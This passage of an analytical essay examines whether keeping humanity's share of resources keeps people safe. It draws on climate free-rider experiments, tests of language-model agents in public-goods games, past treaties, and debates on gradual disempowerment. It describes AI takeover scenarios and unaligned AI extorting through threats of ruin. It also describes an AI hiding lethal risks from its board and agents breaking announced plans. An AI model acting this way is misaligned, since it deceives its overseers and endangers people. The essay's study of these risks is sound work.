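Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, used a similar game to test whether people who suffer climate damage pay more to prevent it. They divided 540 students in Nottingham into 90 groups of six. Each student started with £40 and, in each of ten rounds, paid £0, £2 or £4 into a climate fund. The target was £120, so a fair share was £20 each. If the fund reached the target, the group's members kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose everything. Players could see what the others had paid but could not communicate.

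Thirty groups played this basic game. The other 60 also faced simulated extreme weather in rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8, which they could avoid by keeping their payments on schedule. In half of these groups, each missed deadline cost every member £1. In the other half, the losses rose from £1 to £4, £8 and finally £16.

Meeting the deadlines cost a group nothing extra, since it had to raise the money anyway. Yet only nine of the 30 groups with small losses and 12 of the 30 with rising losses met all four. Contributions rose just before the deadlines and then dropped. Most groups in every version still reached £120, and the climate losses made little difference to how many did. In the basic game, at least nine of the 30 groups fell short.

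Success depended mainly on who was in the group. Milinski and Innocenti call anyone who paid less than £20 in total an extortioner, and everyone else a fair player. Of the 540 students, 190 (35%) were extortioners. Suppose two extortioners in a group of six pay £10 each. The four fair players can still reach the target by paying £25 each, which leaves them with £15 each and the extortioners with £30 each. If the fair players pay only £20 each, the fund ends at £100, and each of them can expect just £2, a tenth of the £20 they have left. They therefore do better by paying £25. In both versions with climate losses, more than half of the fair players paid more than £20.

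Extortion stops working when too few people are left to exploit. If four extortioners pay £10 each, the other two players have to give all their money to reach the target. In one group with four extortioners, the other two paid £40 and £28, which was enough to reach the target, but the one who paid £40 was left with nothing. In general, groups with more extortioners were more likely to miss the target, and when they did, the extortioners lost out too.

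Every player began with a sixth of the group's money, so starting wealth cannot explain why some finished far ahead. The extortioners gained because the fair players were unwilling to let the group fail.

The Max Planck Society's press release *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) puts extortioners at around 40% of participants across several studies and describes them as a fixed type that cannot be disciplined. The experiment supports only part of this. A player's first payment predicted the total fairly well, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. But no player could discipline another, so the experiment did not test whether extortioners can be disciplined. The weather losses hit generous and stingy players alike, whereas players in Fehr and Gächter's game could punish chosen individuals. The £20 cutoff is also crude, because it classes someone who paid £18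 as an extortioner.

### AI agents in the same games

An owner could let a program make such decisions. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) found that delegating made people more cooperative in a climate game like the one in Nottingham. This may be partly because choosing a program in advance commits its owner to a plan. But the players' gains were very unequal, and most players said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves, according to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

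Language models are closer to the capable advisers that the share argument assumes. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called GovSim. In one version, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk, and the remaining fish double in number. Together they can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the fish die out. Two other versions use a pasture and a river.

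The best of 15 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sustained the resource for 12 months in eight of its 15 runs, and most models never did. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four established agents, GPT-4o's successes fell to five out of 15. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to the models being unable to work out the long-term effects of their catches. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%.

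Newer models reason much better, but that can also lead them to conclude that they would gain by free-riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of each model play 15 rounds of Gürerk's game. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20, slightly more than people had. OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, contributed an average of 5.4, and gave 5 or fewer 69% of the time. Yet o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, contributed about 11 on its medium setting and never gave 5 or fewer. All the reasoning models in the study came from one company, and two of them played only a single game, so the results don't show that reasoning makes models selfish in general.

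*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models in the climate game that the Nottingham students played. Each group consisted of six copies of one model, and the chance of losing everything if the group missed its target ranged from zero to 100%. In some games, the instructions added that only the player's own final cash mattered. A player's fair share was again 20 of their 40 units.

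| Model | Groups reaching the target, all risk levels | Average paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk when only own cash matters | Paid at 90% risk when only own cash matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 20.9 | 0.3 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 18.0 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 37.4 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

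When there was no risk of disaster, a contribution helped nobody, but four of the five models paid anyway. They seem to have paid out of habit rather than after weighing what the money would achieve. Telling Claude and Gemini that only their own cash mattered almost ended these payments. However, both still paid a full share when the risk was 10%, even though players could then expect 36 units each if the whole group kept its money, instead of 20.

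At 90% risk, most models paid their share even when told to be selfish. The threshold makes this less surprising, because it weakens the temptation to free-ride. But groups that pay exactly the required amount have no margin for error. Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round, so its groups nearly always missed a target they could have reached by repeating their previous payments. Groups of six Gemini agents never failed, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

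Owners could also change their agents' instructions after seeing what works for others. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to write strategies for a selfish or a public-spirited user, then simulated 512 users who copied the choices of those who earned more. In groups of 64, between 81 and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents. These groups' total earnings were between 4 and 23% of the way from the worst possible to the best, depending on the game. For groups of four, the range was 57 to 91%. With so few members, some groups consisted entirely of public-spirited agents and earned enough for others to copy them.

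Imitation did less harm in the simulations by Huynh and colleagues, where groups always had six members. When the population was larger than one group and the risk was 50 or 90%, imitation favoured Gemini, which contributed its exact share. When everyone belonged to one group, it favoured Qwen, which contributed the least.

Agents can also announce plans and propose rules, but they do not always follow the plans or adopt the rules. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a fishing game in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing, then took five fish because the others had caught none and the lake could sustain the catch. In another game, it announced a catch of two but took none to make sure the lake survived. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in a failing fishery wrote laws that would have saved the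 group, including some that removed members, but then voted them down.

### From games to real owners

No real owner lost money in these tests of language models. The agents followed short instructions, played for points and mostly had equal stakes. As *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out, every agent in GovSim has the same right to fish, whereas real owners differ greatly in power. The agents also could not sign a contract that a court would enforce. Many of the models were small and cheap, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compares 25 models, reports that cooperation differs between companies and between generations of models.

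Experiments in which people hand over real decisions to AI are rare. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a small subset of which involved structured delegation. Some evidence suggests that behaviour in games carries over to other work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) links how models play such games to how well teams of them do simulated scientific tasks. But helping a team with a common goal is easier than giving up an owner's money to benefit strangers.

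The games are more informative about the effect of instructions. One sentence about the owner's interests changed several models' behaviour even when the risk was zero, so an owner can't assume that other people's agents will stay generous just because they are generous by default. How much those agents contribute to a shared good will depend largely on their owners' incentives, as it has in agreements between countries.

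### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. As with carbon dioxide, the harm depends on the total emitted worldwide. Yet under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has joined, governments have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it covers, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

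One rich country, the United States, stood to gain enough from cutting CFCs to act alone. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. The long-run benefits to Americans, mainly from avoided skin cancers, would be worth about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and about $3.6 trillion if others joined. Alternatives to CFCs were also feasible, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could expect to profit from selling them.

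The treaty made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later stop selling to them too. Each country that joined shrank the market outside the treaty, which increased the pressure on the rest to join. According to a 1996 study by Duncan Brack, South Korea had expected to expand its CFC industry but joined partly because of these trade rules.

China and India would not join the Montreal Protocol without a promise of payment. They used few CFCs in 1987, but could have offset much of the other countries' cuts as more of their people bought refrigerators. In 1990 the richer members agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching from CFCs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in spending. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to make the cuts.

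Monitoring has detected at least one serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because a virus that survived in one country could spread again to all the others. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, the disease was killing about 2 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

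Penalties played little part in eradicating smallpox. Each country gained from getting rid of the disease at home, and where a government lacked money or staff, others could supply them. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Eradication was also easier because the vaccine was cheap and survived hot weather, the rash made cases easy to spot, and no animal carried the virus.

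The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million, and the countries that still had the disease paid about two thirds of it. The United States, which no longer had smallpox, had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself. Even so, raising the money was hard, and the World Health Assembly approved the first budget by only two votes. The campaign against polio, which began in 1988, has been much harder. Most infected people have no symptoms, so cases are difficult to find. Governments and donors have spent around $20 billion, but wild poliovirus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

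### Climate agreements

Climate agreements have had weaker incentives. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada, which announced in 2011 that it was leaving, faced no penalty for missing its target. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty if they miss them. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Fossil fuel emissions are now about 70% higher than in 1992, when countries adopted the first climate treaty.

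| | Ozone layer | Smallpox | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination rule | Sum | Weakest link | Sum |
| Penalty for refusing | Loss of trade | Hardly needed | Almost none |
| Payments to poorer countries | Covered the extra cost | Vaccine, money and staff | Far below the cost |
| Monitoring | Company and government reports, air samples | House-to-house searches for cases | National reports, air samples, satellites |
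| Cheap substitute or remedy | Within a few years | From the start | For much electricity, less so for steel and cement |
| Party willing to pay alone | The United States, for its own cuts | None, but the total cost was small | None |

The ozone treaty had nearly every advantage, so it's hard to say which one was decisive. Monitoring is not enough by itself, since countries know roughly how much carbon dioxide each of them emits and the total has kept rising. Penalties aren't always necessary either, since smallpox was eradicated without them. Both efforts probably succeeded largely because the remedy was cheap, which reduced what each country had to give up.

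The same is now happening with part of the climate problem. German subsidies and Chinese factories helped cut the price of solar panels by around 90% in the 2010s, and many countries now buy them to save money. Where clean production still costs more, penalties may help. In January 2026 the European Union began to apply a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement, which gives foreign producers a reason to cut emissions even if their governments do not. The charge affects only goods sold to the EU, unlike the ozone treaty's trade rules.

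Wealth brought influence in these cases mainly when its owners could use it to pay or exclude others. The trade rules on CFCs worked because the United States and Europe were large markets. But China and India, which together had about 3% of the world's income in 1990, won a fund and a long delay because of the damage they could later do to the ozone layer. Somalia was one of the poorest countries, and nobody could eradicate smallpox without its cooperation. In climate talks, the size of the American economy has made it easier for the United States to walk away, because few countries want to start a trade war with it. Small island states pressed hardest for a limit of 1.5 °C and got it into the Paris Agreement as a goal, but they had little to offer or withhold that would make larger countries keep to it.

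## What follows for the claim that keeping a share keeps people safe

An island state could keep its share of the world's income through investments abroad while the sea covered its last village. Whether its people would be safe depends on what "safe" means. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, complained to Christiano that people, himself included, confuse the strategy-stealing assumption with the stronger idea that matching an unaligned AI's influence would be enough for things to turn out well.

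The share-preservation claim is easier to test as three separate claims:

1. The resource claim: human groups keep their fraction of the resources that matter in the long run.
2. The survival claim: the members of those groups stay alive.
3. The conditions claim: they live in decent conditions and have a say over them.

The resource claim is closest to what Christiano set out to defend, but it doesn't guarantee the other two. For example, a trust fund can still hold money after the family it was set up for has died, and a prisoner can have a large bank balance.

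### Gaining a larger share by not contributing

If the climate gets worse for everyone equally, no group's fraction of the world's wealth changes. Protecting shared goods can change those fractions, and so threaten the resource claim, because groups don't all contribute equally. Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, pointed out in a comment on Christiano's essay that smaller groups have less reason to contribute to public goods, such as avoiding extinction, but benefit just as much from what larger groups contribute. Smaller groups may therefore end up with a disproportionate fraction of resources.

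In the model of ten groups with 10 units each, a group that commits to giving nothing keeps all 10 while the others keep 9 each, and the shared good falls only from 9.09 to 9. The holdout's share of the wealth left in private hands rises from 10% to:

10 ÷ (10 + 9 × 9) = 11%

This advantage can compound. Suppose the groups save what they keep and earn the same return, and the nine continue to give a tenth of their wealth each round. The holdout will have 24% of private wealth after ten rounds and just over half after 21. If all ten groups refused to contribute, each would still have 10%, but there would be no shared good.

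The holdout's gain depends on its commitment. If it chose freely again in the second round, it would contribute more than the others because it was richer, and all ten groups would end up with the same private wealth again. But an unaligned AI that has no use for a breathable atmosphere will contribute nothing even without a commitment, because it doesn't want the good.

A group's size also affects what happens to its share, as Finnveden suggested. In the example where one group holds 28 units and pays for the whole shared good, its share of private wealth falls from 28% to 16%, while each small group's share rises from 8% to 9.3%.

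The holdout gains more slowly when the shared good costs less. If the nine gave only 1% of their wealth in each round, the holdout would need 219 rounds to reach half of the total wealth. Christiano reasoned similarly about saving. He estimated that if other people save 99% of their income and one person saves 95%, that person's share will have fallen by about half when the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in strict proportion to saving, the fall is only about 30%.) He thinks that keeping humans safe and comfortable would take a very small part of a rich economy's output. If he is right, free-riding shifts shares too slowly to weaken the resource claim much.

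### Wei Dai's button game

A party willing to risk ruin may be able to gain much faster. Dai illustrated this with a game between two players, A and B, in which at most one can win.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A would like to win but would much rather see B win than have both lose. B cares only about winning. The game has three stages:

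1. A can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Surrendering makes B the winner.
2. If A passes, B gets the same choices. If B presses, there is a 60% chance that B wins and a 40% chance that both lose.
3. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

The solution comes from working backwards. At stage 2, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press. A can foresee this at stage 1, and its options are therefore worth:

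- Press: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8
- Pass, after which B presses: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- Surrender: 2

So A surrenders. It would prefer that both players pass, which is worth 2.5 to it, but B has no reason to keep a promise to pass once its turn comes.

A could copy B's strategy perfectly well. It has the same button with the same odds, and it even gets to use it first. It loses because a 40% chance of ruin costs it more than it costs B. Changing how much each player values the other's victory makes this clearer:

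| A's value for B's victory | B's value for A's victory | What happens | Chance that A wins | Chance that both lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Both pass | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | A surrenders | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 2 | A presses | 60% | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | A presses | 60% | 40% |

Two cautious players do well when they meet. A cautious player who meets a reckless one either gives up the prize or, if the reckless player moves first, runs a 40% risk of losing everything.

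Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this game because her shares always add up to one, while here both players can end up with nothing. Suppose the button instead gave the presser a 60% chance of winning and the opponent the other 40%. Pressing would then be worth 2.6 to A, more than passing or surrendering, so A would press and win 60% of the time.

A's weakness also depends on how bearable it finds B's victory, because A surrenders only if that victory is worth more than 1.8 to it. If B were an AI that meant to cover the Earth with data centres, people might value its victory at close to zero and press the button. The AI would then gain nothing by threatening ruin, but people would still face a 40% chance of losing everything.

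### Whether the long run is constant-sum

Greenblatt replied that if people have almost completely solved alignment, the contest is mostly constant-sum for those who care mainly about long-run resources. He conceded a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay. As in Christiano's argument about distant stars, ruining one planet would hardly change the total resources available.

Dai doubted that even the stars are a fixed prize. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's essay *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which describes settlers who use up resources in a race to claim more. In Dai's own simple model, two players each own half of one galaxy and burn some of it to compete for a second. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A ends up with:

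(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The first term is what A keeps of the old galaxy, and the second is its share of the new one. In equilibrium each player burns 0.25, half of what it started with. They split the new galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each. If both had burned only a token amount, each would have finished with almost 1.

More players make this worse. If ten players each start with a tenth of the first galaxy, then by the same formula each burns 90% of its holding. Each still gets a tenth of what remains, but the total is 1.1 galaxies instead of 2.

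In this model, more effort always wins more territory, which Greenblatt doubts. He thinks a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources could send out an enormous number of probes at close to the highest possible speed, so burning more would gain little. He has physics on his side about speed, since going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy, but a probe travelling 100 light years would arrive only 11 months earlier. Dai accepted the point about speed but answered that rivals could send more ships instead, or warships. Greenblatt said he hadn't looked into the question seriously, and the two did not settle it.

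Dai's argument about war is harder to dismiss. Even if war never happens, its possibility means the total isn't fixed. A party that can credibly threaten mutual destruction can use the threat to get a better deal, and a party that cares about the world can't do the same. Greenblatt expected negotiation to be fairly easy, given the kinds of goals he thinks the parties are likely to have, but a party can lose even when negotiation is easy. In the button game, A loses by giving way at once, although nobody takes a risk and no other outcome would be better for both players.

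Defenders of the share argument can fairly say they never treated the fixed total as exact. One participant counted only two of Christiano's eleven exceptions as violations of it, and thought people mostly use the strategy-stealing assumption to look for specific reasons it might fail. Greenblatt's approximation may well be good enough for the resource claim.

Christiano suggested setting aside preferences about the near future and considering only people's preferences about the long term. This doesn't help much with the conditions claim, because it leaves out most of what people want from the Earth. Under this approach, those who care less about the long term count for less, which may give an unaligned AI a one-time advantage. For example, if humans with 99 units spent half of them on present life, and an AI with 1 unit spent nothing, the AI's share would rise from 1% to about 2%. Humanity's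 share of the stars would fall only slightly, but the 49.5 units that humans spent might have bought everything that people now alive care about.

Dai raised a related objection, that an unaligned AI might get the resources it needs by using up resources that humans need. If the humans' AI systems copied this strategy, people might find out too late what they had wanted to keep. Dai then withdrew the objection because Christiano meant such copying to be an interim strategy, which people would replace, perhaps within 1,000 years, before they used most of the universe's resources. This is reassuring about resources beyond Earth, but 1,000 years is more than enough time to cut down every forest on Earth. An AI that did so to increase its owner's influence could still preserve the owner's full share.

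### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a future in which the survival claim also fails. In his scenario, software takes over the management of most companies because those that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so courts find little to object to, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they can no longer stop the companies. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, gradually run out.

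Critch told several versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in a third the banks automate themselves to keep up. All of them end the same way, because competitive pressure drives the process whoever carries out each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the wanderer soon rejoins them. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI might therefore change very little, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

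In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked why companies that were loyal to their shareholders would behave like this. If food or oxygen were desperately short, he argued, an aligned AI would put as much effort into securing them as other systems put into building factories. An aligned chief executive, he said, would also explain the danger to the board. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the disasters in the stories came from ordinary misalignment between AI systems and their owners.

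Critch answered that the owners fail to bargain. A board might at first meet regularly with its automated chief executive to check that the system's decisions match what the board wants. Companies that skip such meetings act faster, so the board drops its own, even though the system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping meetings, but none manages to arrange this, and antitrust law may prevent such an agreement.

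He also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, because small errors add up over many decisions. For example, if each decision has a 99.99% chance of respecting the owner's wishes, the chance that 10,000 decisions all do so is 37%.

Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board content while knowing its actions will lead to the board members' deaths is a central example of misalignment. This seems right, because a board that asks its AI to move faster hasn't asked it to withhold information about the oxygen supply.

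Critch then tried another explanation, in which two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a subculture in one of them cares more about efficiency and power. The subculture makes its own culture more productive, in steps too small to alarm anyone, and the other culture copies it to keep up. Eventually the power-seeking parts of both cultures cooperate with each other better than the original cultures do. Christiano asked why people who only want power would outcompete people who want human flourishing and invest just as much. He also saw no reason why American and Chinese manufacturers, for example, would share what they knew instead of selling it. Critch said he would try to sort out the confusions in a new post, and the exchange ended without agreement.

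### Whether shared goods supply the missing step

Another participant in the same discussion came close to an explanation that doesn't depend on an AI being disloyal. A shareholder can end up worse off even as her shares gain value, if the company raises its share price by poisoning the society she lives in.

Suppose ten owners each have a company run by a perfectly faithful AI. Each company can do something that earns its owner 3 units but does 10 units of damage to a shared good, 1 unit to each of the ten owners. An AI that serves only its owner's interests will recommend going ahead, because she gains 3 and loses 1. If all ten companies go ahead, each owner gains 3 and loses 10, for a net loss of 7. An owner who holds back alone loses 9, because she earns nothing and the other nine companies still do their damage.

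Every AI in this example can explain all this to its board. No system lies or drifts from what its owner wants, and more frequent meetings wouldn't help. This is the trade-off that Christiano asked Critch to spell out.

However, it explains only part of Critch's story. Owners can keep their farmland by refusing to sell, and a rich group can desalinate its own drinking water. Oxygen is shared, but the atmosphere contains about 1.2 million Gt of it. Burning fossil fuels uses roughly 40 Gt a year, so at that rate it would last about 30,000 years. A much larger economy could use it faster, but the owners would still have a long time to reach an agreement.

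Their incentives also change when the danger is deadly. Suppose the ten companies' actions together create a 10% chance of killing everyone, and each owner values her life at 1,000 units. Each company adds 1 percentage point to the risk, an expected loss of 10 units for its owner. That is more than the 3 units she earns, so her AI will advise her to stop. With 10 million owners and the same total risk, each owner's expected loss from her own action is only 0.00001 units, and every AI will recommend continuing. The survival claim is therefore more secure when a few large owners decide than when millions of small ones do.

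Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, thought that real power was concentrated enough for a bargain. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than 40% of the world's output and an even larger share of its AI and computing. He thought that with honest AI advisers, their leaders would know that they were about to die along with everyone else. These countries were also few enough to reach an agreement and strong enough to slow down without falling behind smaller rivals. Shulman expected this to work more like avoiding nuclear war than like "cosmopolitan altruistic optimal climate mitigation timing".

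Shulman's comparison gives much stronger support to the claim that keeping a share keeps people alive than to the claim that it protects their living conditions. Leaders who would stop a process that was about to kill them might still allow one that made the Earth hotter and uglier every year. Shulman also accepted that the situation could change if small companies or countries matched the great powers in AI or weapons before anyone could prevent it. Critch gave at least a 10% chance this century to a race between cultures that ends in human extinction, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single AI system or group.

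Christiano also considered whether power-seekers might win because keeping the environment fit for humans became very expensive relative to total output, but he found no version of this plausible. For most goods he is probably right, since a very rich economy could clean a lot of water with a small part of its output. Waste heat is a harder case, because limiting it would mean giving up growth on Earth. Even if industry could move into space, an owner who kept her factories on the ground could gain while the others moved theirs.

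### Efficient bargains and the power of a majority

Christiano gives two general replies to worries about shared goods. The first is that agents with different goals should come close to efficient outcomes, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, because otherwise they could all gain from a better deal. The second is that a majority can stop a minority that is doing harm.

The first reply is about the size of the total, not about how people divide it. In the model of ten groups, every efficient agreement provides 50 units of the shared good, but the other 50 units could belong to anyone. Under the equal plan, each group keeps 5. Suppose instead that nine groups cooperate fully and the tenth stays out:

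| | Nine groups that cooperate | Group that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each | 5 | 0 |
| Private use of each | 5 | 10 |
| Level of the shared good | 45 | 45 |
| Private use × shared good | 225 | 450 |
| Share of all private wealth for each | 9.1% | 18.2% |

When the other nine acted separately, staying out raised a group's share of private wealth to only 11%. The better the others cooperate, the more a holdout gains. The nine could persuade it to join the efficient plan, but only by letting it keep at least 9 of the 50 private units, again 18%.

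The majority therefore needs to be able to compel the holdout as well as cooperate. It could tax the holdout or refuse to trade with it, as members of the ozone treaty did with countries that stayed out. Humans with 99% of the world's resources can probably do this to an AI with 1%, if they can find it and agree to act. But a human group with a tenth of the resources can't compel anyone by itself, and those with the other nine tenths could use the same power to impose their preferred climate or news service on it. The power to compel a minority supports the claim that keeping a share keeps humanity as a whole safe, but it doesn't give each group a say.

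A minority may also be able to threaten the majority. Christiano's seventh exception, value-sensitive bargaining, covers cases where a difference in goals gives one side an advantage in making a deal. As Finnveden summarised it, a party could threaten to destroy something valuable, for instance by causing extinction, and the outcome would be hard to predict. Shared goods are especially exposed to such threats because people can't move something like the biosphere out of reach, as they can their money.

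Suppose the majority values the biosphere at 100 units, and a minority that doesn't need it makes a believable threat with a 10% chance of destroying it. The majority would spend up to 10 units to remove the threat. If it first spends 2 units on vaccines, clean air and monitoring that cut the chance of success to 1%, it would spend at most 1 more. These amounts don't depend on the minority's share of the world's resources, except that the share must be large enough to carry out the threat.

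The majority could also refuse ever to give in to threats, which would leave the minority with less reason to make them. This policy works best against an opponent who wants something and believes the majority won't give in. It doesn't protect against someone who would be happy to carry out the threat anyway.

### The dispute over intent alignment

Greenblatt cited Christiano's and Kosoy's objections to Critch when he disputed the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that intent alignment is not enough. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, answered with a hypothetical contest. Two teams of people and AI systems compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. One team asks its AI for as much power as possible. The other also asks for power, but insists that its people stay in charge. Krueger expected the first team to win and its people to lose control.

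Greenblatt asked why only one team should survive, and whether the careful team would lose ground once or continually. If two teams start as equals and the careful one loses 2% of its relative power once by staying in charge, it ends up with 49.5% of the total. If it loses 2% every week, it has only 26% after a year. Greenblatt's case is strong if a loyal AI can run the business freely and hand over the proceeds later, because the owners then give up very little by keeping control.

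Krueger also described a risk that remains even when an AI is completely honest. The AI might tell its owner that it can build a more powerful successor that would keep her ahead of her rivals, but that the successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned. A worried owner could accept. If ten groups each took this gamble independently, the chance that all ten successors were aligned would be only 35%. A group that refused and kept its own AI perfectly loyal would still share the biosphere with the other nine.

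Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, questioned whether powerful people direct their institutions as freely as Greenblatt assumes. In his view, chief executives and prime ministers often serve the company or state they nominally lead, and get money and status in return. He also doubted that anyone was seriously trying to align today's AI systems with individual people. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry may help it grow even if nobody who works there or lives under it would have chosen that.

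Kulveit's objection matters most for the conditions claim. A shareholder with a loyal AI can vote to protect her dividends, but she can influence the climate or the news only through governments and other large institutions. The disagreement is also partly about which claim to test. In Greenblatt's view, people could lose most of the biosphere and still be in control. Kulveit and his colleagues consider people disempowered if they can no longer get such institutions to respond to what they want.

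Intent alignment would make some of the necessary agreements easier, since a loyal AI could draft a treaty, check whether others were keeping it and tell its owner honestly what she would lose without it. But a loyal AI would also help its owner stay out of the treaty if she expected to gain by staying out and told it to help.
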